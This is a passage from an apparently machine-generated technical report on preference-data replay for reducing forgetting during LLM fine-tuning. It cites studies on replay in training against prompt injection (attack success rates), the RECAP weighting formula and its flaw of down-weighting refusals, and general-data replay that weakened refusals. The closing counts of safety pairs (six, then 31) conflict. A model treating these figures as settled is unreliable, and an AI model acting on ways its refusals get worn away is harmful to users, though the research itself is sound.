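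The parameter filter, which limits what the new task can overwrite, raised the final score more than the new loss, which sets how hard to train on each old pair. Plain replay scored 49.1. Adding the loss alone raised this to 51.8, the filter alone to 55.6, and both together to 57.4.

*COPA* (2026) tests which pairs to replay when a model is trained against one kind of prompt injection after another. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time when the researchers replayed stored examples equally often, and 3.5% of the time when they favoured examples with a small margin between the good and bad responses.

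Supervised replay of a model's worst answers does harm because it makes those answers the training target. A preference pair still marks the better response correctly even if the model barely prefers it, so pairs with narrow margins are good candidates for replay as long as their labels are right. Under this rule, few safety pairs with wide margins would be replayed until their margins shrank.

### Changing the weight during training

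A fixed weight may be too large for some abilities and too small for others. Phan and colleagues tried to adjust the weight automatically while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. They trained it on reasoning problems with RLVR and replayed general data on locating objects and reading text in images. The table shows three of their nine tests: picking out part of an image, mathematics with diagrams, and questions from blind people about their photographs.

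| Training | Picking out part of an image | Mathematics with diagrams | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.1 | 26.3 | 50.8 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 62.5 |
| Replay with equal weights | 65.2 | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| Replay with changing weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 40.8 | 62.0 |

Equal weights protected the first ability but reduced the model's progress on the other two. RECAP, the version with changing weights, kept nearly all of both the first ability and the progress on the others, and it did better than equal weights on all nine tests.

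RECAP gives each reward or loss k the score s_k = c_k + i_k. Here c_k is its average over the previous window of training steps divided by its average over the current one, and i_k measures how much it fluctuates. With K rewards and losses in total, the weight is

λ_k = K · exp(s_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(s_j/T),

with T set to 5.

That temperature makes the weights nearly equal. Late in training, reasoning accuracy had a score of about 1.3 and the settled rewards about 1.0, so their weights differed by only 6%. The weights may have differed more early on, when some losses were falling quickly, but it is hard to see how a difference this small could add nearly five points in mathematics. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the gain.

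The formula also has a flaw: RECAP would slightly reduce the weight on refusals just as the model was losing them. If the loss on replayed refusals doubled from one window to the next, c would fall to 0.5. Even with the extra fluctuation, the score would drop to about 0.74, and the weight would be about 5% lower than for a loss that had stayed level. Phan and colleagues did not test RECAP on preference data, where a developer could reverse this part of the formula.

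### When replay makes behaviour worse

*CapTrack* provides the clearest evidence that replay is not always safe. It adapted models to legal work with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence, and compared a mixture of legal and general data with legal data alone, keeping the total amount of training the same. Adding general data reduced forgetting for some abilities and models but increased it for others, most often in default behaviour, such as refusals and reply length, and in following instructions reliably.

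In a related comparison, they replaced the legal mixture with data from Tülu 3, a large general collection. Models then got worse at refusing unsafe requests but retained more of their ability to answer in a required format. General data can therefore weaken a behaviour that a developer wants replay to protect.

These results differ from the more favourable ones partly because the researchers replayed different kinds of data. LifeAlign replays pairs on which the same model had already trained. *CapTrack* used models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and the general data it replayed were presumably not the data that had shaped those models' refusals and style. Training on such data moves the model towards a different standard for good answers, much as text from another source increased forgetting in Marek and colleagues' chip-design experiment.

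The results also depend on the tests used. Marek and colleagues tested knowledge, which is often the last thing to decline, and Phan and colleagues tested images and reasoning. *CapTrack* counts a shift towards shorter replies as forgetting, although some users might prefer them. It also kept the total amount of training fixed, so its models without general data trained on more legal data. The comparison can help a developer decide how to divide a fixed amount of training, but it doesn't show the effect of adding replay to the same legal data.

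### How current pipelines reuse old data

Some developers keep all their earlier preference pairs. *SIRI* (2025) describes an earlier method, GSHF, that adds each round's new pairs to a growing dataset. After five rounds of equal size, the first round makes up a fifth of the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to include recent responses that takes less compute: developers generate one batch from the current model before a DPO run and mix it with existing pairs.

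*Thomson* (2026) describes a stage called Rehearsal DPO, designed to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened. It reuses existing prompts on mathematics, safety, science, instructions and several languages, but a group of open models writes new responses. An AI judge from a different model family then compares these responses to produce new preference labels, using the original answer as a guide. Because other models write the responses, the pairs may still differ from what the policy itself would write.

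*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a model trained with both replay and informativeness-driven selection. Jupiter-N is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super adapted for British use, with supervised fine-tuning on Welsh, British culture and computer tasks. From 226,000 recorded computer tasks, Drayson kept the 30,000 on which Nemotron's next-word predictions were most uncertain. To protect existing abilities, Drayson added answers written by Nemotron and some of Nemotron's original training data. These made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the computer tasks are long.

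The adapted model scored slightly higher than Nemotron on instruction following and school mathematics, and it completed fewer harmful tasks (73.4% compared with 78.6%, with reasoning switched off). A developer can therefore select hard examples and keep these abilities, but this doesn't show that replay was responsible, because the comparison is with the unmodified Nemotron.

Replay can also carry forward the gaps that selection created. In the invented pool introduced at the start of this report, the mixed-outcome filter kept 3,992 prompts. If a developer labelled one pair for each and saved a random 20% for the next round, as LifeAlign does, the store would hold about 798 pairs. Around 18 would be in rare languages and six would be about safety. Reserving places in the store for each stratum would stop later rounds from reducing those numbers further, but the developer would have only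 31 safety pairs to draw on unless they had also paid to label some of the prompts the filter rejected.
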